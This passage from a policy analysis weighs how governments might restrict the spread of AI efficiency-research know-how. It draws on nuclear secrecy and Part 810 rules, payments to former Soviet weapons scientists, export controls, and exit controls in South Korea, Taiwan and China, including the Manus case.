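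The Act forbids passing Restricted Data to someone without authorisation, but it does not forbid creating it. In practice this restricts research too, because a team cannot work without talking. If Congress applied the same rule to efficiency research, two founders without clearances could not lawfully discuss their ideas with each other. A researcher working alone with AI agents might get much further than a lone physicist could in 1954. A court would have to decide whether typing a secret into another company's model counts as communicating it.

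Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" the data will be used that way faces up to ten years. The section applies to anyone who has the data, lawfully or not, so it still covers people after they leave a job.

These offences would be poorly suited to ordinary spinouts. A researcher who told American colleagues about a cheaper training method would not obviously have reason to believe that doing so would injure the United States or benefit a foreign country. Publishing the method would more clearly give the researcher such a reason, because foreign developers would read it.

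### The Progressive case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and the magazine said the information was already public. The government replied that some of it was not, and that public facts could become secret again if an author combined them in a dangerous way.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), federal district judge Robert Warren blocked the article after finding that it contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from it, which would take a large industry and a group of talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". A startup gets the same benefit from a recruit who remembers which experiments failed.

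American courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said that case was different because the papers were historical and no statute specifically covered them. He also reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair, while wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war.

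The Act punishes anyone who "communicates" Restricted Data, and Warren held that this includes printing it in a magazine. Other lawyers doubted this reading. A 1979 article in the New York Law Journal objected that national security statutes usually treat communicating and publishing as different acts, and that the government had lost on this point in the Pentagon Papers case.

No higher court settled the argument. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, the government abandoned the case after other newspapers published the information, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that November. Quist describes the case as the only time the government has gone to court to enforce its control of Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. It is therefore still unsettled whether the Constitution lets the government silence people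 about technical information they worked out for themselves.

An AI secrecy law would probably have a harder time in court than the Atomic Energy Act did. Judge Warren relied on the danger of nuclear annihilation and found that the harm would be direct and immediate. A paper that makes training 20% cheaper is one of many that each add a little to a risk, and experts disagree about how large the total risk is. A government could still use Warren's argument that wrongly allowing publication would be worse than wrongly banning it, if it had strong evidence that cheaper training would soon give many people the ability to cause a catastrophe.

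The case also shows that an injunction may delay disclosure only briefly. It kept one magazine from publishing the facts for months, while people it did not bind went on assembling them. A machine-learning paper can spread in less time, and a reader with a few chips can check whether its method works.

### Permission to help a foreign programme

The Atomic Energy Act prohibits people under American jurisdiction from helping, directly or indirectly, to produce special nuclear material abroad unless the Secretary of Energy authorises it. A federal regulation known as Part 810 sets out how to get that authorisation. Unlike the Restricted Data laws, which protect secrets, Part 810 covers help that involves no classified information.

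The rule applies to individuals as well as companies. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "assistance" to include instruction, skills, training and working knowledge, so an engineer who took no files can still break the rule by giving advice. There are two kinds of authorisation.

| | General authorisation | Specific authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | Reactor design for a company in a listed country, such as France or Japan | Reactor design for a company in an unlisted country, such as India |
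| Enrichment, reprocessing and other sensitive technology | Never covered | Always needed, whatever the country |
| What the exporter does | Starts work and reports it within 30 days | Applies and waits for approval |

To grant a specific authorisation, the Secretary must find that the activity would not be "inimical" to American interests. The State Department must agree, and three other agencies give their views. The Secretary considers how much the help would add to the recipient country's existing capabilities and whether that country could get comparable help elsewhere. The availability of help elsewhere would often favour an AI researcher's application, because several countries have capable developers and many methods are public.

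The Department of Energy approved 385 specific requests between 1980 and July 2019, or about ten a year, according to its *Introduction to 10 CFR Part 810* (2019). A similar office for AI might have to deal with thousands of researchers, many of whom change projects every few months. A wait for permission that is acceptable for a reactor contract could last longer than the AI project itself.

Until 2015, Part 810 listed the countries for which nuclear assistance needed specific permission. It now lists the countries for which it does not, as the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains, so assistance to any country that officials have not considered needs specific permission by default. An AI rule could likewise list the permitted research topics. The regulator would not have to publish a description of each forbidden method, but the rule would also block harmless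 topics that nobody had thought to list.

### What Part 810 does about memory

Employers of nuclear engineers can give departing staff a course on their remaining duties to the government. The Department of Energy's *Continuing Obligations Under 10 CFR Part 810* (2018) distinguishes non-competes, which are between the engineer and the company, from legal duties that last after the job ends. Departing engineers can then sign the department's one-page *Certification of Training and Acknowledgment of Continuing Obligation*.

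The course corrects several misconceptions that an AI researcher might share. A conversation can count as assistance even if nothing is written down, and so can teaching foreign engineers to interpret documents they already have. The rule applies whether or not the old employer considered the information confidential, because it concerns nuclear technology, not ownership. The course also advises engineers to be careful when someone at a conference asks an off-topic question.

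Part 810 thus covers tacit knowledge much better than trade secret law does. The government only has to show that a person gave unauthorised help with a listed activity, not that a particular secret left a particular company. An American who rebuilt a centrifuge abroad from memory, as Gernot Zippe did, would need a specific authorisation.

The scope of the rule is unclear, though. The same course advises that information found only through search engines or Wikipedia does not count as public. Morgan Lewis (2018), a law firm, objected that this contradicts the regulation, which exempts anything the public can freely access. The firm also disputed the advice that consultants must make sure their work for an American company does not end up abroad. It argued that if a consultant in Ohio advises a company in Texas, and the company builds the advice into software for Saudi Arabia, the company,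 not the consultant, needs permission.

For a research limit, the exemptions matter more than these disputes. Like ITAR, Part 810 does not apply when American citizens or permanent residents share technology with one another inside the United States. It also exempts research whose results are ordinarily published. The department gives the example of a company-funded university project, which is exempt if the university may publish everything but covered if the company can first remove its trade secrets. Congress and the department wanted nuclear science to stay open, but open publication is one of the main ways restricted AI research would reach everyone.

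The rule does apply inside the United States when the listener is a foreign national without permanent residence. Telling a Chinese citizen in Tennessee about reactor technology counts as an export to China, though hiring that person does not. If the same test applied to AI, a spinout with one foreign founder on a temporary visa might need a licence to hold its own research meetings. An all-American spinout doing the same work would not need one, however much compute its methods saved.

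Enforcement has been slow and fairly rare. Allen Ho, a naturalised American engineer, recruited nuclear experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned company design reactor parts with less research time and money. He arranged their contracts, travel and payments. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison* dates the conspiracy from 1997 to April 2016, when prosecutors charged him. He pleaded guilty and received 24 months in prison and a $20,000 fine. CNN (2017) called the case rare.

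Ho's scheme lasted almost 19 years, longer than the transformer architecture has existed. Prosecutors could trace foreign payments and trips to China, but someone who advises a foreign AI laboratory by video call in return for shares would leave less evidence.

A rule signed in December 2022 lets the Energy Department impose civil penalties without a criminal trial. The maximum that year was $112,131 (Department of Energy, *Part 810 Conference*), which is about two weeks' pay for a researcher earning $3 million a year.

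### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

Secrecy and licensing rules rely on the threat of punishment. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed instead to fund civilian research by former Soviet scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet collapse had ruined these scientists' pay, and Western governments feared that states such as Iran or North Korea would hire them. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) opened in Moscow in 1994 to fund the research, and a sister centre followed in Ukraine.

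Teams at former weapons institutes proposed projects, and the foreign governments chose which to fund. The centre paid participants directly and free of tax, so the institutes could not keep their wages. By about 2010 it had committed about $850 million to roughly 2,700 projects involving more than 70,000 people. That is about $12,000 per participant over the whole period, including equipment. Many participants worked only part-time on the projects and kept their old jobs.

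Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. By then the Russian government had more money for its own scientists and was less willing to have foreigners in its weapons institutes.

For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but those with Russian grants were not.

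This evidence for paid alternatives is encouraging but has two weaknesses. First, some people who tell an interviewer they would consider a job may never take it, while others may hide their willingness. Second, Western funders did not choose recipients at random. Scientists with good English and friends in the West may have been more likely to win a grant and less likely to want to move to North Korea.

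Ina Ganguli found a better comparison in a different programme. In 1993 a foundation financed by George Soros gave $500 each to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, which could then exceed a year's salary. Applicants qualified if they had published enough papers in leading journals. *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) compares scientists on either side of the cut-off, who were otherwise much alike. For scientists near the cut-off, a grant more than doubled their publications and made them more likely to stay in science.

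A grant that keeps scientists in research may not keep them in Russia. It might remove their need to emigrate, or it might help them publish the papers that win them jobs abroad. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (2015), Ganguli found that the more productive scientists were more likely to emigrate. The Michigan inventors showed the same pattern. A modest payment to everyone may therefore be least effective at retaining the people a government most wants to keep.

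The Soros grants helped scientists continue work they already liked. A government that wanted to stop AI efficiency research would also have a harder task, because it would be paying researchers to give up work they like.

### What auditors found

The US Energy Department ran its own programme for weapons scientists alongside the ISTC. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, criticised it in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). Auditors examined 97 projects that had paid about 6,450 people and found that more than half had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The auditors interviewed officials at 22 institutes, and those at 10 did not think their scientists posed a proliferation risk.

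Targeting was poor because projects needed technicians and junior staff as well as senior weapons designers, and because institute directors wanted to spread the money around. The donors also relied heavily on institutes to report who had dangerous knowledge, and the institutes had a reason to include too many people.

The auditors also found that the money helped institutes recruit and keep younger scientists. Some of these institutes still worked for the Russian military. Foreign grants for civilian projects could therefore free other funds for weapons, or train a new generation in the skills that worried the donors. An AI laboratory could similarly accept public money for safety research and move its own budget to efficiency work.

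It is still uncertain whether the payments prevented any proliferation. There are few public cases of former Soviet nuclear designers moving to hostile states, which could mean that the programmes worked or that few designers would have gone even without them. Many had families, homes and strong patriotism, and those who did want to leave could often find a better life in the West or in Russian business. A government that paid AI researchers to change subject would face the same uncertainty, because it couldn't tell whether a researcher who stayed put would have left without the payment.

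### Material, plants and private firms

Controls on nuclear knowledge have always worked alongside controls on physical goods. A designer who knows everything about a bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department licenses advice under Part 810, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of nuclear material and equipment. If someone evades the controls on advice, the export controls can still stop the project.

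Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines limits on research with tracking of chips for this reason, and would ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. But about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. Much efficiency research could therefore continue below the 16-chip limit, and each success would let the unmonitored chips do more. Centrifuges had a similar but milder effect by making enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide, though a better formula alone could not enrich uranium.

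Nuclear technology also developed in the opposite order from AI, starting in government and moving to companies. The American government had built the first bombs and controlled nearly all the important information when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Companies joined later, on the government's terms. From 1955 they could apply for permits to see secret information with civilian uses, and some of their staff needed only a limited clearance. Officials gradually released more information as the field became commercial.

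AI began in universities and private firms, and thousands of people without clearances, many of them not American citizens, already know its unpublished methods. A new category of born-secret AI research would immediately classify what they know. The government would have to clear them quickly or order them to stop discussing those methods with colleagues. It would also have to decide which methods were already too widely known to protect. Officials could more easily manage a category limited to methods that haven't been invented yet, because nobody would already know them.

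### What paid alternatives would cost

Soviet scientists were cheap to help because their salaries had collapsed. AI researchers have rising salaries and competing offers, and a paid alternative must also give them interesting work and the chips to do it. The yearly cost is

cost = *N* × (*p* + *r*)

where *N* is the number of researchers, *p* is pay per person and *r* is the research budget per person.

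The estimates below are for 300 researchers, roughly the number of efficiency specialists at a few developers, and for 3,000, which would include many people in neighbouring fields. The pay figures are assumptions. The modest case resembles a very good university or government post. The middle case pays $1 million, with a research budget of $600,000, the cost of a year's AI use at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher. The generous case is for people with strong rival offers. None of the cases includes the cost of offices or administration.

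| Case | Pay | Research budget | 300 researchers | 3,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $400,000 | $100,000 | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| Middle | $1 million | $600,000 | $480 million | $4.8 billion |
| Generous | $4 million | $1 million | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |

In the middle case, paying 3,000 researchers for one year would cost more than five times what the ISTC had committed by 2010, and paying 300 would cost a little over half of the ISTC's total. A rich country could afford either programme, but the larger one would be hard to defend to voters because most of the money would go to people who are already wealthy.

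The cost per person diverted is higher, because the government would also pay people who were never going to continue the research elsewhere. If a fraction *s* of recipients would otherwise have continued it, and the payment stops all of them, each diversion costs (*p* + *r*)/*s*. Based on the earlier estimates, *s* is between 4% and about 40%. In the middle case, each diversion would cost $40 million a year if *s* is 4% and about $4 million if it is 40%. If the payment persuades only half of those who would have continued, these figures double.

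Better targeting would lower the cost. The government could pay only people who resign, but then researchers would have a reason to threaten to resign. It could pay only those with a record of successful efficiency research, but that would reward young researchers for entering the field just before the rule took effect. The programmes that paid Soviet weapons scientists largely avoided this problem because nobody could become a Soviet weapons designer after 1991.

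A cheaper version would have licensed developers pay most of the cost. They already employ these researchers, and a licence could require them to offer permitted work at the same pay for several years. Public money would then be needed only for people who wanted to leave anyway, perhaps to run an independent laboratory for AI safety or medicine with its own chips. Because the grant would pay for work done and not penalise anyone for competing, it should also avoid most conflicts with California's law on non-competes.

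Even generous grants would not attract everyone. Discovery Loop's seed round came to about $28 million for each of its 43 founding team members. That money is for the company, but their shares could become worth a great deal. Others, like Jerry Tworek, care more about the research question than the pay.

The payments, like a bar on former staff, might have to last as long as the research limit. Paying 3,000 people for five years at the middle-case rate would cost $24 billion.

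## Moves abroad and controls on leaving

A former employee of a licensed developer who founds a startup in San Francisco is still subject to American law. Officials can demand the startup's records, and Congress can extend the research limit if too much research escapes it this way. Neither can do much once the researcher has joined a laboratory in Paris or Beijing, where the government may have no research limit and may be recruiting. In May 2025 the European Union announced €500 million to attract foreign researchers, and that October China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers who do not yet have a Chinese employer.

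Many AI researchers in the United States have another country to go back to. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, traced the careers of people who published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the top researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

Government controls on researchers' moves abroad range in severity from requiring a licence to share certain knowledge to barring the researcher from leaving the country.

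### American export law and the research exclusion

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Someone can export technology by emailing it abroad or by explaining it to a foreign colleague in California. Lawyers call the conversation a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Green-card holders do not count as foreign under these regulations or under the Part 810 rules on nuclear assistance.

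Someone who explains a technology to a foreign national usually needs an export licence only if the technology is on the control list for that person's country. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the change. The rule covered only weights, so a researcher who explained a cheaper training method to a French colleague would ordinarily have needed no licence. The June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable showed that officials can apply export powers to AI within days, but it controlled access to finished models.

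The regulations also exclude information that anyone can obtain, for instance from a website or an open conference, and technology that arises from fundamental research. They define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. The second exclusion applies only if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted secrecy restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Research at either a company laboratory or a university can qualify.

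The fundamental research exclusion reflects a 1985 directive by President Reagan, which said that the government should classify fundamental research if it needed to control it, and otherwise leave it unrestricted. The exclusion would have an odd effect under a research limit, because a researcher who took a listed efficiency method to a foreign startup and kept it secret could need a licence, while one who joined a foreign university and published the method probably would not. The government could withdraw the exclusion for efficiency research, but it would then be regulating the content of academic science, which raises constitutional problems that *The Progressive* case left unresolved.

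### Americans in Chinese chip plants

Section 744.6 of the regulations restricts what "US persons" may do for certain foreign projects, even when no American technology is involved. The term covers citizens and green-card holders wherever they live, and anyone physically in the United States. The rule was originally about weapons, but on 7 October 2022 the bureau extended it to China's most advanced chip plants. From 12 October, US persons needed a licence to supply or service equipment and materials for plants that made chips beyond set limits, such as memory chips with 128 or more layers.

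Companies reacted at once. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. American equipment makers pulled engineers out of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large Chinese memory-chip maker. Yangtze Memory reportedly asked its own American staff in core technical posts to leave.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the Americans who resigned. The Wall Street Journal found 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month, but these were people the rule might affect, not confirmed departures. Social media claims that every American in the industry had quit overnight were certainly wrong. The bureau soon explained that the rule did not cover clerical work. A year later it exempted individuals who worked for companies based in the United States or in a group of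 allied countries, which allowed an American engineer at ASML, for example, to go back to work.

Some Americans could keep their posts by changing nationality. Gerald Yin founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley. The company's reports listed him as an American citizen, then as a Chinese citizen from 2025. The departures did not halt the industry. Less than a year after the rule, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than the American limits were meant to allow.

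A similar rule for AI could make it unlawful for Americans to do efficiency research abroad without a licence. Drafters could model it on the weapons provisions of section 744.6, which already cover employment that a person knows may assist a listed project. Prosecutors would have to show only that the person did the work, as under Part 810. The bureau can also notify people individually that they need a licence, which would let it describe a sensitive method in a private letter instead of a public list.

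The weakness is the definition of a US person, which covers a Chinese or French citizen on a work visa only while they are in the United States. The rule would therefore be weakest for the people with the most reasons to emigrate. It would also be awkward to apply to friendly countries. An American at Google DeepMind in London might need permission for research that they could lawfully do at a startup in San Francisco.

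### South Korean contracts

South Korea goes further by imposing duties on staff who know designated technologies. A 2006 law protects "national core technologies", and a second law, in force since August 2022, gives stronger protection to "national advanced strategic technologies". Both lists focus heavily on manufacturing, including memory chips, displays and batteries.

Under the 2022 law, a company that holds a strategic technology can designate key specialists and sign contracts with them that may bar them from joining a foreign company in the same field for a set time after leaving. The company can also ask the government for a specialist's travel records if it fears a leak. These contracts target moves abroad, so an engineer can go from Samsung to its Korean rival SK Hynix without the government treating the move as a threat to the nation.

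Leaking a strategic technology abroad carries at least five years in prison in South Korea. For national core technologies the minimum is three years, and an amendment that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine to 6.5 billion won, about $4.5 million. Courts have been much more lenient than these penalties suggest. Of 33 first-instance judgments from 2021 under the 2006 law, about 61% ended in acquittal and 27% in a suspended sentence, according to the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby. In response to complaints about leniency, the country's sentencing commission recommended longer terms from July 2024.

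Sentences have since risen in some cases. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese competitor. That December prosecutors charged ten more people over technology leaks to CXMT. They alleged that one researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand, which avoided the download records employers normally check.

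Courts can be slow even when the employer wins. A memory-chip designer left SK Hynix in July 2022 after promising not to join a competitor for two years, then went to the American company Micron. In early 2024, a Seoul court ordered the designer to stop working there, with a penalty of 10 million won for each day of violation. By then, only about five months of the two years remained. If AI know-how loses half its value every eight months, as assumed earlier, it would have lost about four-fifths of its value before the order was issued.

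South Korea has also paid people to stay. In 2023 its patent office hired 30 experienced chip engineers, whose average age was nearly 54, as examiners, partly to keep Chinese companies from recruiting them after retirement. The small programme used their knowledge without restricting anyone's travel.

### Taiwanese travel permits

Taiwan requires people who work on "national core key technologies" with substantial government funding to get official approval before visiting mainland China. The requirement comes from a 2022 amendment to the law on relations with the mainland, and it continues for three years after they leave the work or the funding ends. A trip without approval can bring a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or roughly $60,000 to $300,000.

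The funding test leaves out most private research. A laboratory that pays for its own work can have equally sensitive knowledge, but its staff can travel freely under this rule. The permit requirement also covers only one destination, so someone who may not visit Shanghai can meet the same people in Singapore.

Taiwan's National Security Act also makes it a crime to take trade secrets in these technologies for the benefit of China or another hostile force, punishable by five to twelve years in prison, or for use elsewhere abroad, punishable by three to ten. In August 2025 prosecutors brought their first case under these provisions, against three people accused of obtaining secrets of TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. One of them had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of a Japanese supplier.

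Another TSMC case shows how hard it is to control a departure that looks harmless. Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice president, retired in July 2025 and joined Intel that autumn. TSMC sued him in November and says he told its general counsel at his exit interview that he planned to join an academic institution. A system that asks departing staff about their next job depends on honest answers, and it also has to allow for people who answer honestly and then change their plans.

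### What China's new regulation permits

China's published law allows the government to stop some people from leaving the country. Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order 841, a regulation on entering and leaving the country, which Xinhua announced on 31 July in *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The regulation took effect on 15 September.

Article 4 covers three groups of Chinese citizens, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). People detained for travel-document fraud or illegal border crossing, and people who return after committing offences abroad that harm national security, can face an exit ban of six months to three years. The third group is people who break rules on export control or the import and export of technology in ways that may endanger "national industrial security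 or technological security". The article sets no time limit for exit bans on this group, and the Commerce Ministry and other central departments can make the decision.

Officials normally have to give a citizen written notice of an exit ban, including the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to challenge it. But Article 6 lets them withhold the notice where it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Technology cases will often involve national security, so some people may learn of a ban only at passport control.

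State Council Order No. 841 is narrower than some headlines suggested. In *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), a note from a Chinese law firm, Song and Guan stress that officials need both a violation and a risk to security, and cannot bar someone from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer. They also say the order creates no new system of exit approvals. The immigration authority made a similar argument in *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times. The article also complained of foreign sensationalism.

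The protection the two conditions offer depends on who judges them. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that security and criminal activity "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", as reported in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). He thought outsiders would learn the real scope only from cases. The law firm's advice to clients supports his caution, because it covers the ordinary ways an AI researcher's knowledge would leave a country. Song and Guan tell companies to review the export-control risk when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor, and they list conversations and remote access among possible transfers of controlled technology.

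Officials already had a broader power under China's 2013 exit and entry law, which lets central departments stop any citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security or interests, even without a violation. Sasha Chhabra, a security analyst in Taiwan, argued in Radio Free Asia's *New rules to protect tech secrets could strand Taiwanese visitors in China* (2026) that the new order fills no gap in enforcement and serves partly as a warning to Chinese people abroad. The order may mainly warn companies and researchers that breaching export rules can now lead to a ban on leaving China.

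### Travel limits known only from anonymous sources

Press reports describe a different and wider practice. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 26 May 2026) reported that government agencies had begun to require leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) pointed out that Beijing had long held the passports of some officials, academics and managers of state companies, but that extending controls to private firms was new. It was unclear whether the limits depended on a person's seniority or role.

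Bloomberg published a second report on 28 September. According to a summary by the Taiwanese site Newtalk, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. The report said this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule applied to every restricted person's family. A Ukrainian summary on InternetUA adds that officials plan to expand the list of people over time.

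These accounts are plausible, but they rest on one news organisation's unnamed sources, and the many outlets that repeated them did not independently confirm them. The reported practice also goes beyond Order 841, which provides for punishing violations, not for requiring people who have done nothing wrong, and relatives who may know nothing about AI, to get permission. Officials may be relying on the 2013 law, or on pressure that a Chinese company would be unwise to resist. A researcher who needs approval but cannot identify the rule requiring it has no obvious way to appeal.

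Limits on relatives give researchers a strong reason not to leave without authorisation. Someone on a business trip is less likely to stay abroad if their children are in Beijing. This may be the most effective part of the reported system, but it is also the hardest to defend, because it restricts people for what a relative knows.

### Manus

The best-documented case is Manus, a startup with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. It launched its product in March 2025, then closed its Chinese offices that summer and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta bought it for about $2 billion. Crellin (2026) notes in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that Manus did not train its own model. Its agents ran on Western models, so Meta acquired a product and the team that knew how to build it.

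The Commerce Ministry announced a review on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Radio Free Asia reports that officials summoned the founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing in March and barred them from leaving during the review. Order 841 took effect six months later, and CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, described it as giving a clear legal basis for bans of this kind.

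In a one-sentence decision on 27 April, the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the purchase the first completed deal that China had ordered undone under its security rules for foreign investment. Officials had also looked at export controls and data rules, but those could not reverse a change of ownership. The decision referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a company, which suggests that the move to Singapore made little difference to the authorities.

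The founders fared better than it first appeared. Tencent and other investors bought the shares back from Meta, and in October Manus raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus raises $500 million after takeover turmoil* (2026, in Chinese). A person familiar with the matter told the Singaporean newspaper that the limits on both founders had ended and that Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore. The company advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. The newspaper's column *How Manus slipped free* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Manus still had more than a hundred staff in Singapore in December.

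The exit ban seems to have worked as leverage. It kept the founders, Xiao and Ji, in China for at most about seven months while the state changed who owned their company, and it ended once the owners were mainly Chinese. But it worked only because the founders went to Beijing when officials summoned them. The next founders in Singapore who are summoned will know what happened to Xiao and Ji, and some may decline to go.

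### The draft export list and services by individuals

On 16 October 2026 China published a draft revision of its list of export-controlled technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The banned items include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or vital infrastructure. Officials and experts quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) said the aim was to protect core technologies while keeping the country open.

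The list affects individuals through Article 4. Song and Guan include the existing version among the rules whose violation can lead to an exit ban. Officials can therefore expand the grounds for barring a researcher from leaving by adding technologies to the list, without changing the exit regulation.

It is less clear whether the draft would cover a person's own work. China's regulations on technology trade define an export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or technical cooperation, and they expressly include technical services. A researcher in Hangzhou who advised an American company on a listed technology for a fee would probably be exporting it, even if no files changed hands. The case would be harder if the researcher emigrated first and took an ordinary job in California, because the knowledge would have left China in the researcher's memory and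 the service would take place entirely in the United States. Officials could argue that the move was the transfer, but the draft's list of technologies does not settle the question.

AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that the draft scheme exempts technology already available through open-source releases or papers, and that foreign users could still reach Chinese models through websites and apps. Like the United States, China would control what its companies keep secret but not published research.

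| Rule | People it binds | What it requires | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 744.6 | Citizens, green-card holders and anyone in the country | A licence to support listed foreign projects | For citizens, no end date |
| South Korea's 2022 law | Specialists who sign a contract with their company | No job with a foreign company in the field | The period in the contract |
| Taiwan's 2022 amendment | Staff on state-funded key technologies | Approval to visit mainland China | Three years after leaving |
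| China's Article 4 | Citizens who break export or technology rules | Staying in China once officials decide on a ban | No stated limit |
| Reported Chinese practice | Selected AI staff and some relatives | Approval to go abroad | Unknown |

### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, says that everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". A state may limit this right by law where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The United States, Britain and South Korea are parties to the treaty, and Taiwan has written it into domestic law. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

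In its General Comment 27 of 1999, the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, said that any limit on the right to leave must be proportionate and the least intrusive measure that would work. In the Committee's view, a state would fail this test if it stopped someone from leaving merely because that person held state secrets. An AI researcher who knows unpublished training methods would have an even stronger claim to leave, since those methods usually belong to a company.

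The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Bartik had worked on rockets for a Russian state enterprise and had signed an undertaking not to travel abroad. After he resigned in 1996, officials refused him a passport for five years. The court found a violation, reasoning that he could have passed on his secrets in many ways without travelling, so keeping him in Russia did little to protect them. That argument is stronger now, because a travel ban does not stop a researcher in Beijing or San Francisco from explaining a training method in a video call.

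Defenders of China's regulation reply that democracies restrict travel too. Global Times cites an Australian law that lets officials cancel a passport on reasonable suspicion of a threat to security, and American rules that let them refuse one if the person's activities abroad are likely to do serious damage to national security. The comparison has some merit, since in *Haig v. Agee* (1981) the US Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's agents. But Agee had announced his plan and was carrying it out. Article 4, as written, also requires a finding about an individual, whereas the approval system Bloomberg describes apparently does not. That system resembles the Soviet practice of refusing exit visas to anyone who had worked with secrets.

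A democracy could probably defend a court order that kept a particular researcher from leaving before a trial for exporting controlled technology, but it could not easily defend a rule that every efficiency researcher must ask permission to take a holiday abroad. Under an actor-based rule, the case for even such a court order is weak, because anyone without a licence may lawfully do the research at home. If a person may freely do the work in Boston, a government can hardly say that it is necessary to stop them from doing it in Toronto.

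### Leaving before the rule applies

Controls on leaving also give people a reason to leave early. Bloomberg suggested, according to InternetUA, that ambitious Chinese researchers may have to choose at the start of their careers between staying for good and moving abroad. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, told a newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, Nusca reports. The Michigan inventors who left for states that did not enforce non-competes were responding to a much weaker restraint than a control on leaving the country.

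A calculation with assumed numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that out of 100 promising graduates, 20 go abroad at once and 15% of the remaining 80 leave later, when they know valuable secrets. In total, 32 leave. If exit controls cut the later departure rate to 3% but raise the number who go at once to 30, the total is still about 32, so the controls don't increase the number who stay.

Whether the controls have failed depends on their purpose. The 30 early leavers take little secret knowledge with them, so the controls are of some help to a government that wants to protect its companies' methods. They help much less if the government wants to stop a kind of research, because a talented graduate can do efficiency research abroad without ever having worked for a licensed developer, and will have missed only the head start that the developer's secrets would have given.

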